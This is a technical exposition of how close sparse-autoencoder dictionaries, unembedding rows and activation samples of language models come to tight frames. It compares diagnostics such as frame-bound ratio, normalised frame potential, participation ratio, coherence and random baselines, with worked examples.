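# Measuring how close learned dictionaries and activation spaces are to tight frames

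## Frames, learned dictionaries and the three objects measured

In linear algebra, a frame is a set of vectors that spans a space, usually with more vectors than the space has dimensions. When there are more, the vectors overlap, and each point in the space can be written as a combination of them in many ways, whereas a basis allows only one. Richard Duffin and Albert Schaeffer introduced frames in 1952 in work on Fourier series, and signal processing engineers later adopted them because redundancy protects a signal against noise and lost coefficients. A tight frame covers every direction of its space equally. Research on the inner workings of neural networks now also produces large sets of overlapping vectors, and it is possible to measure how close each set is to a tight frame.

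### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes its input in layers. The state of one layer at one position in a text is a list of d numbers called the activation vector. In the small language model Pythia-70M, d is 512. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Under this hypothesis, the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … over all features, where xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction.

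A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than d features must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of every feature that overlaps it. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. Overlap does less harm when features are sparse, because features that interfere are seldom active together. The survey *Feature Superposition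 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, that overlapping directions count as superposition only if some decoder can still recover the feature values to a stated accuracy.

The feature directions in a real network aren't known in advance, so a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, estimates them from activation vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. This produces the sparse code, a long list of numbers (latents) that are mostly zero. The decoder then reconstructs the activation vector by adding up a fixed set of direction vectors, weighted by the latents. These direction vectors are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction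 error plus a penalty on the size of the code. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every atom at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the atoms longer and the code smaller. They also use the same matrix for the encoder and decoder. In designs that learn separate matrices, the dictionary is the set of decoder columns.

A dead feature is an atom whose latent never fires on a large sample of data. Some latents stop firing during training and then receive little signal that would help them recover. Shi and colleagues cite work in which 90% of the latents in very wide dictionaries were dead when no countermeasures were used.

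### Frame bounds and tightness

Casazza, Kutyniok and Philipp, in *Introduction to Finite Frame Theory*, define a frame by an inequality. The vectors w₁, …, wₙ form a frame for a d-dimensional space if there are constants 0 < A ≤ B < ∞ such that, for every vector x,

A‖x‖² ≤ Σᵢ ⟨x, wᵢ⟩² ≤ B‖x‖².

The middle term adds up the squared inner products of x with all the vectors, so it measures how strongly the set as a whole responds to x. In finite dimensions, every finite spanning set satisfies the inequality for some A and B, so the useful quantity is how far apart the two constants are.

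The frame operator S is the d-by-d matrix Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ, and the middle term of the inequality equals xᵀSx. The best possible constants are therefore the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S, which we call the frame bounds. For example, an orthonormal basis of a 512-dimensional space is still a frame if its first vector is repeated until it appears 513 times, but its bounds are then 1 and 513. This is because xᵀSx equals 513 when x is the repeated vector and 1 when x is any other basis vector.

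A frame is tight when A = B. S is then A times the identity, so its d eigenvalues all equal A. The eigenvalues of S always add up to the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors, so a tight frame of n unit vectors has A = n/d.

The smallest example with any redundancy consists of three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Adding up the squares of the first coordinates gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, and the second coordinates give 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. The cross terms cancel, so S = 1.5 I. (Frame theorists call this the Mercedes-Benz frame, and Casazza and colleagues shorten its vectors by a factor of √(2/3), which brings the bound to 1.)

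Tightness gives a very simple reconstruction formula:

x = (1/A) Σᵢ ⟨x, wᵢ⟩ wᵢ.

The vector x = (2, 0) has inner products 2, −1 and −1 with the three vectors. Multiplying each vector by its inner product and adding the results gives (3, 0), and dividing by 1.5 recovers x. If a frame is not tight, S stretches some directions more than others, so recovering x requires applying the inverse of S instead of dividing by a single number.

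The formula returns the vector x, not the feature values that produced it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) assigns red, green and blue to the three vectors above and writes each colour as a weighted sum of them. A dark red with weights (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with weights (1, 2/3, 2/3) then give the same point in the plane, so no decoder can tell them apart, however tight the frame. The answer is unique only under an assumption of sparsity, here that at most two of the three colours are present, which rules out the salmon.

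### What plays the part of the frame vectors

The definition asks only for a list of vectors, and a language model with a sparse autoencoder attached supplies at least three such lists.

One of the three objects measured is the dictionary, with the decoder columns as frame vectors. Building a unit vector in the dictionary's weakest direction requires coefficients whose squares sum to at least 1/A, so a small lower bound A means that the dictionary can reach some direction only with large coefficients. S includes every column, whether or not its latent ever fires, so a dead feature of unit length counts as much as a live one.

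Another list of vectors comes from the unembedding matrix, the last matrix of a language model, which has one row for each token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. The inner product of a row with the final hidden state is that token's score, before any bias is added. When the rows are the frame vectors, the middle term of the frame inequality is the sum of squared scores over the vocabulary. If the rows formed a tight frame, this sum would depend only on the length of the hidden state, and the direction of the hidden state would affect only how much each token contributes to the sum.

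The activation vectors themselves can also form a frame, with one vector for each sampled position in a text. The experimenter chooses how many positions to sample. *Probabilistic frames* (Ehler and Okoudjou, 2011) extends the definition of a frame from lists of vectors to probability distributions, replacing the sum with an average. The frame operator becomes the average of hhᵀ over activation vectors h, which is their second-moment matrix. Averaging divides both A and B by the number of samples, so their ratio does not change. A distribution with no preferred direction is tight, and its bound is the mean squared length divided by d.

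This second-moment matrix is uncentred, whereas the covariance matrix is computed after subtracting the mean activation m. The second-moment matrix therefore equals the covariance matrix plus mmᵀ. If m is large, this term can produce the largest eigenvalue, so a set of samples may look far from tight before centring and much closer to tight afterwards.

In all three lists, longer vectors contribute more to S. A vector of length 3 contributes as much as nine unit vectors in the same direction, and a zero vector contributes nothing. Many sparse autoencoders fix the lengths of their atoms, whereas the lengths of unembedding rows and activation vectors result from training.

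### Why tightness seemed likely

The case for expecting tight dictionaries starts from interference. In the linear version of the model that Elhage and colleagues study, the training loss has one term that rewards representing a feature and another that penalises the squared inner product of every pair of features. Suppose that n features have unit-length directions in d dimensions and that all pairs matter equally. The squared inner products of all pairs, including each vector with itself, add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S. The eigenvalues must sum to n, and numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. The total squared overlap between different vectors is therefore at least n(n − d)/d, and only tight frames reach this minimum, as Shi and colleagues set out. The three vectors at 120 degrees reach it, because their six ordered pairs each have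 a squared inner product of 1/4, and the total of 1.5 equals 3(3 − 2)/2.

There is also reason to think that training could find such an arrangement. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (2021) treats the same sum, which frame theorists call the frame potential, as an energy under which vectors on a sphere repel one another somewhat as electric charges do. The theorem states that every local minimum of this energy is a global minimum, so vectors moving downhill under this force alone would have no worse local minimum to settle in.

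Real training does not minimise this energy alone, and the argument has several weaknesses. A ReLU removes negative interference without adding error when only one feature is active, so an overlap of −0.5 is then less harmful than one of +0.5. Features also differ in importance and in how often they occur together. Finally, the minimum above applies to a network that reads each feature along the direction it used to write it. Shi and colleagues show that if the readout directions are free, the best linear readout of uncorrelated features with equal variance leaves an error of n − d, in units of that variance, for any set of directions that spans the space. With such a readout, a tight frame has no advantage over a loose one.

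A network can use its space fully without its features forming a tight frame. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as its squared overlap with itself divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, itself included. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies, and the capacities can add up to at most d. When they add up to exactly d, the features fall into mutually perpendicular blocks, each tight within its own subspace, but the blocks may have different bounds. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five unit vectors in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis. The first three have capacity 2/3 each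 and the other two 1/2 each, so the total is 3 and the space is fully used. But the eigenvalues of S are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so the set is not tight. A modest gap between the frame bounds therefore does not prove that space is wasted.

The unembedding has a separate precedent in classification networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recall that when these networks are trained well past the point of fitting their data, the final weight matrix comes to resemble a simplex, a tight frame of d + 1 vectors at equal angles. A language model's vocabulary usually has far more than d + 1 tokens, so the precedent is suggestive at best. The interference argument does not apply to activation samples, because they are not directions that a network must keep apart. A tight set of samples would mean that activity has the same average power in every direction.

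### Tight does not mean incoherent

Tightness depends on the total overlap between vectors, which can be at its minimum even when two of the vectors overlap completely. The coherence of a set is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its vectors. For example, two copies of an orthonormal basis together give S = 2I, so the set is perfectly tight. But each vector has an exact duplicate, so the coherence is 1, the worst possible value, and the set would be useless as a dictionary for telling features apart.

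Low coherence does not guarantee a nearly tight frame either. For example, 1,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions can have a cosine of 0.05 between every pair, which gives a coherence of 0.05. Because the overlaps all have the same sign, they add up along the vectors' common direction. The frame operator S has an eigenvalue of 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95 in that direction and 0.95 in every direction orthogonal to it, so the upper frame bound is about 54 times the lower.

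Both properties matter for recovering features, and a theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues keeps them apart. They let each of n features be active independently with probability p, read every feature along its own direction, and apply a bias and a ReLU. For unit vectors with upper frame bound B and coherence μ, this procedure identifies exactly the active features, with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

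p ≤ (1/B) · (1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6).

The bound B cannot fall below n/d for unit vectors, and it equals n/d only when they are tight. The theorem therefore allows fewer features to be active at once in a loose dictionary, even if its coherence is small. High coherence also lowers that number, by reducing the term in the bracket. For the doubled basis this term is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. That is the correct result, because two features on the same direction always give the same reading.

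## The diagnostics and how they relate

The measures of tightness for a whole dictionary are all functions of the eigenvalues of S, so one eigendecomposition is enough to compute them all. If W is the d-by-n matrix whose columns are the n atoms, then S = WWᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. This takes little compute even for a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of atoms, because S is only d by d. Software that works on W directly returns its singular values σᵢ instead, where λᵢ = σᵢ². Two of the naming clashes described below come from the difference between σᵢ and σᵢ².

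### The frame-bound ratio

The frame-bound ratio B/A is λ₁/λ_d. It compares the direction that the atoms cover most strongly with the one they cover most weakly, and it equals 1 for a tight frame. Multiplying every atom by the same constant leaves it unchanged. The ratio depends only on the two extreme eigenvalues, so the other d − 2 can lie anywhere between them without affecting it.

If the atoms don't span the space, λ_d is zero and the ratio is infinite. Floating-point arithmetic usually turns that zero into a tiny positive or negative number, so a huge or negative ratio generally means that the atoms miss at least one direction. It is then useful to report the rank and the ratio over the non-zero eigenvalues, which measures tightness within the span.

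Papers also differ on what "condition number" means. Casazza and colleagues define the condition number of an operator such as S as its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, which is B/A. Numerical software usually divides the largest singular value of a matrix by the smallest, which for W gives the square root of B/A. A dictionary with "condition number 10" may therefore have a frame-bound ratio of 10 or 100, depending on whether the condition number is that of S or W.

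Some authors measure tightness by the upper bound alone. Bajwa and Pezeshki, in *Finite Frames for Sparse Signal Processing*, describe the largest singular value of W, which is √B, as such a measure. This is reasonable for unit atoms, since B cannot fall below n/d, but B can be near that minimum even when the atoms don't span the space. If they form a tight frame for 511 of 512 dimensions and have no component in the last, B is only 0.2% above its minimum, while B/A is infinite.

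### The normalised frame potential

The frame potential, the sum of the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of atoms, equals tr(S²). *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) gives its minimum for vectors of any length: if the squared lengths add up to L, the potential is at least L²/d, and only tight frames reach this value. Since L = tr S, dividing the potential by its minimum gives the normalised frame potential,

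Φ = d · tr(S²) / (tr S)².

This is the mean of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean. A mean square is a variance plus a squared mean, so

Φ = 1 + (s/m)²,

where m is the mean of the eigenvalues and s is their standard deviation. The fraction s/m is the coefficient of variation. In one of the examples in *Cross Frame Potential*, a set of vectors in the plane has potential 13 against a minimum of 12.5, so Φ = 1.04. Its two eigenvalues must add up to 5 and their squares to 13, so they are 2 and 3. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation 0.5, and 1 + 0.2² is again 1.04.

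Φ uses all the eigenvalues, but it is much more sensitive to strong directions than to weak ones. In a 1,000-dimensional space where 999 eigenvalues equal 1, Φ is 3.18 if the last eigenvalue is 50 and 1.001 if it is 1/50, although B/A is 50 in both cases. A few weak or missing directions barely change Φ because they have little effect on the sum of the eigenvalues or the sum of their squares.

It follows that neither number determines the other, although each limits it. When B/A = r, Φ can be at most (1 + r)²/4r, so a ratio near 1 guarantees a potential near 1. In the other direction, the standard deviation of d numbers limits how far any one of them can lie from the mean:

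m(1 − √((d − 1)(Φ − 1))) ≤ A and B ≤ m(1 + √((d − 1)(Φ − 1))).

For d = 512 and Φ = 1.05, the upper bound B is at most about six times the mean eigenvalue. The lower limit on A is then negative, so it doesn't constrain A. It becomes positive only when Φ is below d/(d − 1), here about 1.002. A published frame potential is therefore almost never enough to determine whether B/A is small.

### Counting the directions in use

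Much of the literature on neural representations reports a number of dimensions instead of a potential. The participation ratio is the commonest such count:

PR = (tr S)² / tr(S²) = d/Φ.

The participation ratio contains the same information as Φ but varies inversely with it. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes it from the squared singular values of weight matrices, which gives exactly the participation ratio of S. If k eigenvalues of S are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank, because lowering one of the k equal eigenvalues gives a value between k − 1 and k.

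If you pick an eigenvector at random twice, independently and with probability proportional to its eigenvalue, the probability of getting the same one both times is 1/PR. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) gives this interpretation, and also writes the participation ratio (PR) as the rank divided by 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the non-zero eigenvalues. It calls the quantity "effective rank", a name that most papers use for something else.

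Effective rank is usually defined as the exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the pᵢ are shares computed from the singular values. *OpticalRec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, follows Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition, which divides each singular value by the sum of all of them to get the shares. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) centres the data first and uses squared singular values for the shares. Squaring makes the shares more unequal, so it never raises the effective rank.

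The stable rank of W is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, or tr S/B. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies the same formula to a covariance matrix instead of a data matrix, which squares the eigenvalues and gives a smaller number.

The table shows these measures for three sets of eigenvalues in 1,000 dimensions. B/A is 50 in every row.

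| Eigenvalues of S | Φ | Participation ratio | Effective rank, from σ | Effective rank, from σ² | Stable rank of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 equal to 1, one equal to 50 | 3.18 | 314 | 992 | 871 | 21 |
| 500 equal to 1, 500 equal to 50 | 1.92 | 520 | 727 | 551 | 510 |
| 999 equal to 1, one equal to 0.02 | 1.001 | 999 | 999 | 999 | 999 |

In the first row, one strong direction cuts the participation ratio to less than a third of d but barely lowers the usual effective rank. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both counts to measure the variety of language-model answers, attributes such gaps to the tail of the spectrum. Entropy gives more weight to the many small eigenvalues than a sum of squares does. For a tight frame, all the measures agree, and each count equals d.

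For every spectrum, the counts in each row follow the same order: stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank from σ² ≤ effective rank from σ ≤ rank. This order lets readers convert some published numbers into bounds on Φ and B/A. If a paper reports an effective rank of 0.9d for a dictionary, under either convention, the participation ratio is at most 0.9d and Φ is at least 1.11. The limit (1 + r)²/4r then implies a frame-bound ratio of at least 1.92. An effective rank bounds B/A from above only if it exceeds d − 1, because any value up to d − 1 is compatible with a missing direction, which makes the ratio infinite. The conversion also requires that the mean was not subtracted first. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centres its embeddings because their shared mean direction would otherwise dominate the spectrum, whereas S keeps the mean of the atoms.

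### The Benedetto–Fickus theorem

For n unit vectors tr S = n, so the minimum of the frame potential becomes n²/d. Fickus and Benedetto (2003), in *Finite normalized tight frames*, proved the result that now carries their names. *Frames for subspaces of ℂᴺ* (2014) states it in three parts:

- Every local minimum of the frame potential is a global minimum.
- When n ≤ d, the minimum is n, and only orthonormal sets reach it.
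- When n ≥ d, the minimum is n²/d, and only tight frames reach it.

A dictionary with fewer atoms than dimensions therefore has a Φ of at least d/n. The same paper extends the theorem to unit vectors confined to an r-dimensional subspace. If n ≥ r, their minimum potential is n²/r, so Φ in the full space is at least d/r.

*Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* gives a short proof that tr(S²) is at least n²/d. A tight frame would have the frame operator (n/d)I. The sum of the squared entries of S − (n/d)I equals tr(S²) − n²/d, and it cannot be negative. Φ − 1 is therefore the squared distance between S and (n/d)I, divided by the squared size of (n/d)I. Because the distance is squared, values of Φ close to 1 make S look closer to a tight frame operator than it is. For example, Φ = 1.02 means that S differs from (n/d)I by 14% of the size of (n/d)I.

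The five-vector example of Ivanov and colleagues, a triangle plus an opposite pair, has frame-operator eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The frame-bound ratio is 2/1.5 = 1.33, and the condition number of W is 1.15. The frame potential is 2.25 + 2.25 + 4 = 8.5, against a minimum of 25/3 = 8.33, so Φ = 3 × 8.5/25 = 1.02. The participation ratio is 2.94, the usual effective rank is 2.99 and the stable rank is 2.5. Coherence has its worst possible value, 1, because the two vectors in the opposite pair lie on the same line.

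*Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* shows that the potential is stationary, meaning that no small movement changes it to first order, exactly when every vector is an eigenvector of S. All five vectors in this arrangement meet that condition. But the set isn't tight, so by the first part of the theorem it cannot be a local minimum, and some movement must lower the potential. One such movement tilts heads and tails by the same angle θ towards the same direction in the plane. The eigenvalues become 1.5 + 2sin²θ, 1.5 and 2 − 2sin²θ, and the potential falls until θ is about 21 degrees, where it is 8.375.

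Training a network with a ReLU may not produce that movement. As long as only one feature is active at a time, the overlap of −1 between heads and tails doesn't increase the loss. Tilting them would increase it by creating a positive overlap with at least one of rock, paper and scissors. A stationary point of the frame potential can therefore be stable under the training loss.

### From cosines to the frame potential

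Many papers report how much pairs of atoms overlap without computing S. If the atoms have unit length, the mean squared cosine q between different atoms is enough to recover Φ. There are n pairs of an atom with itself, each contributing 1 to the potential, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different atoms, which contribute q on average. Hence tr(S²) = n + n(n − 1)q, and multiplying by d/n² gives

Φ = d/n + d(n − 1)q/n.

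In the five-vector example, the triangle contributes six ordered pairs with squared cosine 1/4, heads and tails contribute two with squared cosine 1, and the other twelve have squared cosine 0. So q = 3.5/20 = 0.175, and Φ = 0.6 + 0.42 = 1.02, as before.

Setting Φ = 1 gives the smallest possible q, which is (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that unit atoms reach this minimum only if they are tight. The largest squared cosine, μ², is at least the average, q, so the coherence μ is at least the square root of the same minimum, which is called the Welch bound. Reaching the Welch bound also requires all the cosines to have the same size, and a tight frame of unit vectors with that property is called equiangular. *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential* (Murdock and Lucey, 2020) uses q as a substitute for μ² because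 an average is easier to optimise than a maximum.

The conversion is exact, but it magnifies rounding errors because it multiplies q by roughly d. For a dictionary of 32,768 atoms in 512 dimensions, the floor of q is 0.001923. A reported value of 0.0020 gives Φ = 1.04, while 0.0019 gives 0.99, which is impossible because Φ cannot be below 1. Measuring tightness precisely therefore requires a mean squared cosine reported to at least four significant figures.

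Other averages support weaker conclusions. The square of the mean absolute cosine is a lower bound on q, so it also gives a lower bound on Φ. The mean signed cosine c determines the length of the sum of the atoms, and the coverage in the direction of that sum implies B ≥ 1 + (n − 1)c. A large dictionary can therefore be far from tight even if its atoms lean only slightly in a shared direction. In the same dictionary of 32,768 atoms, if the mean cosine were 0.01, B would be at least about 329, roughly five times the mean eigenvalue of 64.

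### Measures for single features

The numbers so far describe the whole dictionary. Elhage and colleagues introduced a measure for one feature at a time, its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩².

The formula for Dᵢ is the same as Scherlis and colleagues' formula for capacity. For a unit vector, 1/Dᵢ − 1 is the total squared interference from all the other features when a network reads feature i along its own direction. In the five-vector example, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each for rock, paper and scissors and 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each for heads and tails. The five values add up to 3.

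Ivanov and colleagues relate Dᵢ to the eigenvalues of S using the spectral measure of a feature, which gives the fraction of wᵢ's squared length that lies in each eigenspace of S. These fractions form a probability distribution over the eigenvalues, and Dᵢ equals ‖wᵢ‖² divided by the mean eigenvalue under this distribution. The vector for rock lies entirely in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 1.5, so its dimensionality is 1/1.5. The vector for heads lies entirely in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 2. Ivanov and colleagues call a feature localised if its vector lies in a single eigenspace, as these two do, and prove that the dimensionalities add up to the rank of W only if every feature is localised.

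A full sum is therefore evidence of localisation, not tightness, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the example, tilting heads and tails by 21 degrees towards the line on which scissors lies changes the eigenvalues to 1.75, 1.5 and 1.75. B/A falls from 1.33 to 1.17 and Φ from 1.02 to 1.005. But rock and paper now have a quarter of their squared length at eigenvalue 1.75 and the rest at 1.5. Their dimensionality is 0.64 each, the other three vectors have 0.571 each, and the sum drops slightly, to 2.994.

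The harmonic mean of the dimensionalities does track tightness. For unit atoms, the values 1/Dᵢ add up to tr(S²), so Φ equals d/n divided by the harmonic mean of the Dᵢ. In the original example, that mean is 5/8.5 = 0.588, so Φ = 0.6/0.588 = 1.02.

Borobia and colleagues use a related measure, the leverage hᵢ = wᵢᵀS⁻¹wᵢ, which describes interference under the best linear readout instead of the feature's own direction. The smallest total squared interference for any linear readout with a gain of 1 on feature i is 1/hᵢ − 1. Leverages add up to d if the atoms span the space, and Dᵢ never exceeds hᵢ. Borobia and colleagues divide the average interference under the best readouts by the floor (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and prove that this ratio is 1 exactly when all the leverages are equal.

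A ratio of 1 does not mean that the frame is tight. For example, suppose two unit vectors in the plane are at 60 degrees to each other, and each is duplicated. All four leverages are 1/2, so the ratio is 1, but S has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The best readout undoes the stretching in S, so the ratio does not reflect it. Unequal leverages are more informative because, for unit atoms, they give a lower bound on B/A that is greater than 1. Every leverage lies between 1/B and 1/A, so B/A is at least the largest leverage divided by the smallest.

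### What a good value buys

Near-tightness has a practical meaning in the recovery theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, where the allowed probability p of each feature being active falls as the upper frame bound B or the coherence μ grows.

The proof uses both quantities. When the network reads a feature along that feature's direction, every other active feature adds its overlap to the result. The bias cancels the average of these overlaps, leaving a random fluctuation. For unit atoms its variance is p(1 − p)(1/Dᵢ − 1), and since 1/Dᵢ = wᵢᵀSwᵢ ≤ B, the variance is below pB for every feature. The readout can fail for a feature only if the fluctuation reaches 1/2. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent terms is far from its mean, bounds the probability of failure using the variance and the largest single term, μ. Summing these bounds over all n features produces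 the logarithm in the theorem.

The lower bound A does not appear in the theorem. Directions that a dictionary misses have no effect on the result, because sums of its atoms never leave their span. In a loose dictionary, using B overestimates the interference for features with a high Dᵢ, because it treats every feature as if it lay along the most crowded direction.

For a tight dictionary whose coherence is well below 1/log n, the theorem allows an expected number of active features somewhat below d/log n. If B is twice the tight value, the allowed number halves. A version of the theorem also recovers the strength of each feature to within an error δ, but its bracket has δ² in place of the leading 1 and δμ in place of μ. Requiring an error of at most 0.1 therefore reduces the allowed number at least a hundredfold, and by more than that when coherence isn't negligible.

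The theorem's constants matter at realistic sizes. For 65,536 unit atoms in 4,096 dimensions and an allowed failure probability of 1%, the theorem requires a coherence below 0.046. If even one pair of atoms has a larger cosine, the guarantee no longer holds for the dictionary, however tight it is. If the dictionary were tight and its coherence were 0.015, the lowest the Welch bound permits, the theorem would allow about 21 active features on average.

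Coherence alone gives a better guarantee at this size. According to results that Bajwa and Pezeshki collect, standard sparse decoding methods recover every combination of K features if K < (1 + 1/μ)/2. That allows 33 features here, with no condition on B. Ivanitskiy and colleagues obtain the same number for their simpler readout on an equiangular tight frame. Tightness gives an advantage only in larger spaces, because the guarantee for random combinations grows almost in proportion to d, while the one for all combinations grows as √d. With 16,384 dimensions and the same ratio of atoms to dimensions, the limits would be about 94 features for random combinations and 66 for all combinations.

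## What random, optimal and toy-model dictionaries score

A dictionary's frame-bound ratio is hard to interpret without a random baseline, which is the ratio for the same number of random unit vectors in the same dimension. A tight frame has a ratio of 1, but 16,384 random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions have a ratio of about 4.84, so a trained dictionary of that size with a ratio of 5 is about as tight as a random one. For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, the random value is only 1.87, so a ratio of 5 would need an explanation.

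### Random directions

Draw n unit vectors independently, with every direction equally likely. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the expected squared cosine between two of the vectors is 1/d. Putting q = 1/d into the formula that converts a mean squared cosine into a frame potential gives the expected value

E[Φ] = 1 + (d − 1)/n.

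Φ hardly varies from one random draw to the next. The squared cosines of different pairs are uncorrelated, and adding up their variances gives Φ a standard deviation of about 2/n, which is 0.0001 for 16,384 atoms. A dictionary of unit atoms has a lower Φ than the random baseline exactly when its mean squared cosine is below 1/d, so papers that report only cosines can still be compared with the baseline.

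The frame-bound ratio depends on the two extreme eigenvalues, which this average doesn't determine. They follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices. As n and d grow with d/n fixed, the eigenvalues of S fill the interval from (n/d)(1 − r)² to (n/d)(1 + r)², where r = √(d/n), and the largest and smallest eigenvalues converge to its ends. Hence, for n larger than d,

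B/A → ((1 + r)/(1 − r))².

With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, r is 0.375. The eigenvalues run from 2.78 to 13.44 around a mean of 7.11, so B/A is (1.375/0.625)² = 4.84, while Φ is 1.14. With 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, r is 0.155 and the eigenvalues run from 29.8 to 55.6 around a mean of 41.7, so B/A is 1.87, while Φ is 1.02. At these sizes, the ratio from a single random draw is usually within about 2% of the limiting ratio. For small dictionaries, generating random vectors and measuring them is safer.

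The table gives the baselines for large random dictionaries of other widths.

| Atoms per dimension, n/d | Random Φ | Random B/A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 34 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 1.02 | 1.7 |

As a random dictionary gets wider, Φ approaches 1 much faster than B/A does. Φ falls to 1.1 at ten atoms per dimension, but B/A doesn't reach 1.1 until there are about 1,760. A wide dictionary can therefore have both an almost perfect frame potential and a frame-bound ratio near 2.

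Frame theorists have long known that random unit vectors approach a tight frame as their number grows. *Geometric Perspective on Concentration Phenomena in Frame Theory* (2026) credits the proof to Goyal, Vetterli and Thao, and credits Bodmann with an early bound on the probability that a finite number of vectors is nearly tight. *Random Tight Frames* (2011) shows that the vectors need not have unit length and can come from different distributions, as long as each distribution is itself tight.

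Near-tightness alone is no evidence of learning, because a sparse autoencoder whose decoder columns start as random directions already has these readings before training. A dictionary with readings close to the random baseline isn't necessarily useless, though. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Korznikov and others on sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. That result may reflect the evaluations more than the dictionaries, but it does mean that distance from the random baseline is a poor measure of quality.

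### The Welch bound and the frames that approach it

The Welch bound, a lower bound on coherence equal to √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), is harder to reach than perfect tightness because only equiangular tight frames attain it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their recovery procedure with such a frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions. Every pair has a cosine of 1/7 or −1/7, and Φ is exactly 1. Random sets of 50 unit vectors in 25 dimensions have an expected Φ of 1.48, and their largest absolute cosine is usually around 0.6.

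Equiangular tight frames exist for few combinations of n and d. For real vectors, when n is greater than d + 1 and different from 2d, the reciprocal of the Welch bound must be an odd integer. That reciprocal is 51.8 for 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions and 28.05 for 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, so no equiangular tight frame of either size exists, and no dictionary of either size can reach the bound.

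Bajwa and Pezeshki define a Grassmannian frame as one with the smallest possible coherence for its number of vectors and dimension. One exists for every n and d, but it need not be tight. For example, the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron form an equiangular tight frame in three dimensions, with a coherence of 1/√5 = 0.447. Five lines in three dimensions cannot be spread further apart than these six, so removing one of the six leaves a Grassmannian frame of five vectors. The eigenvalues of its frame operator are 2, 2 and 1, so B/A = 2 and Φ = 1.08.

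The rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails arrangement also has five vectors in three dimensions. Its coherence of 1 is worse than the icosahedron set's, but its B/A of 1.33 and Φ of 1.02 are both closer to the tight value.

This conflict fades as the number of vectors grows. *On the Search for Tight Frames of Low Coherence* (2020) proves that, in a fixed dimension, the configurations it finds by optimisation approach tightness as vectors are added. In its numerical experiments, these configurations are tighter than random ones. It also shows that random vectors have much higher coherence than the optimum.

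For the two dictionary sizes above, the estimated coherence of random vectors is about six times the Welch bound. Among the 134 million pairs formed by 16,384 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is typically about 0.12, compared with a Welch bound of 0.019. For 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the values are about 0.21 and 0.036. The frame potential is much closer to its minimum, within 14% for the first dictionary and 2% for the second.

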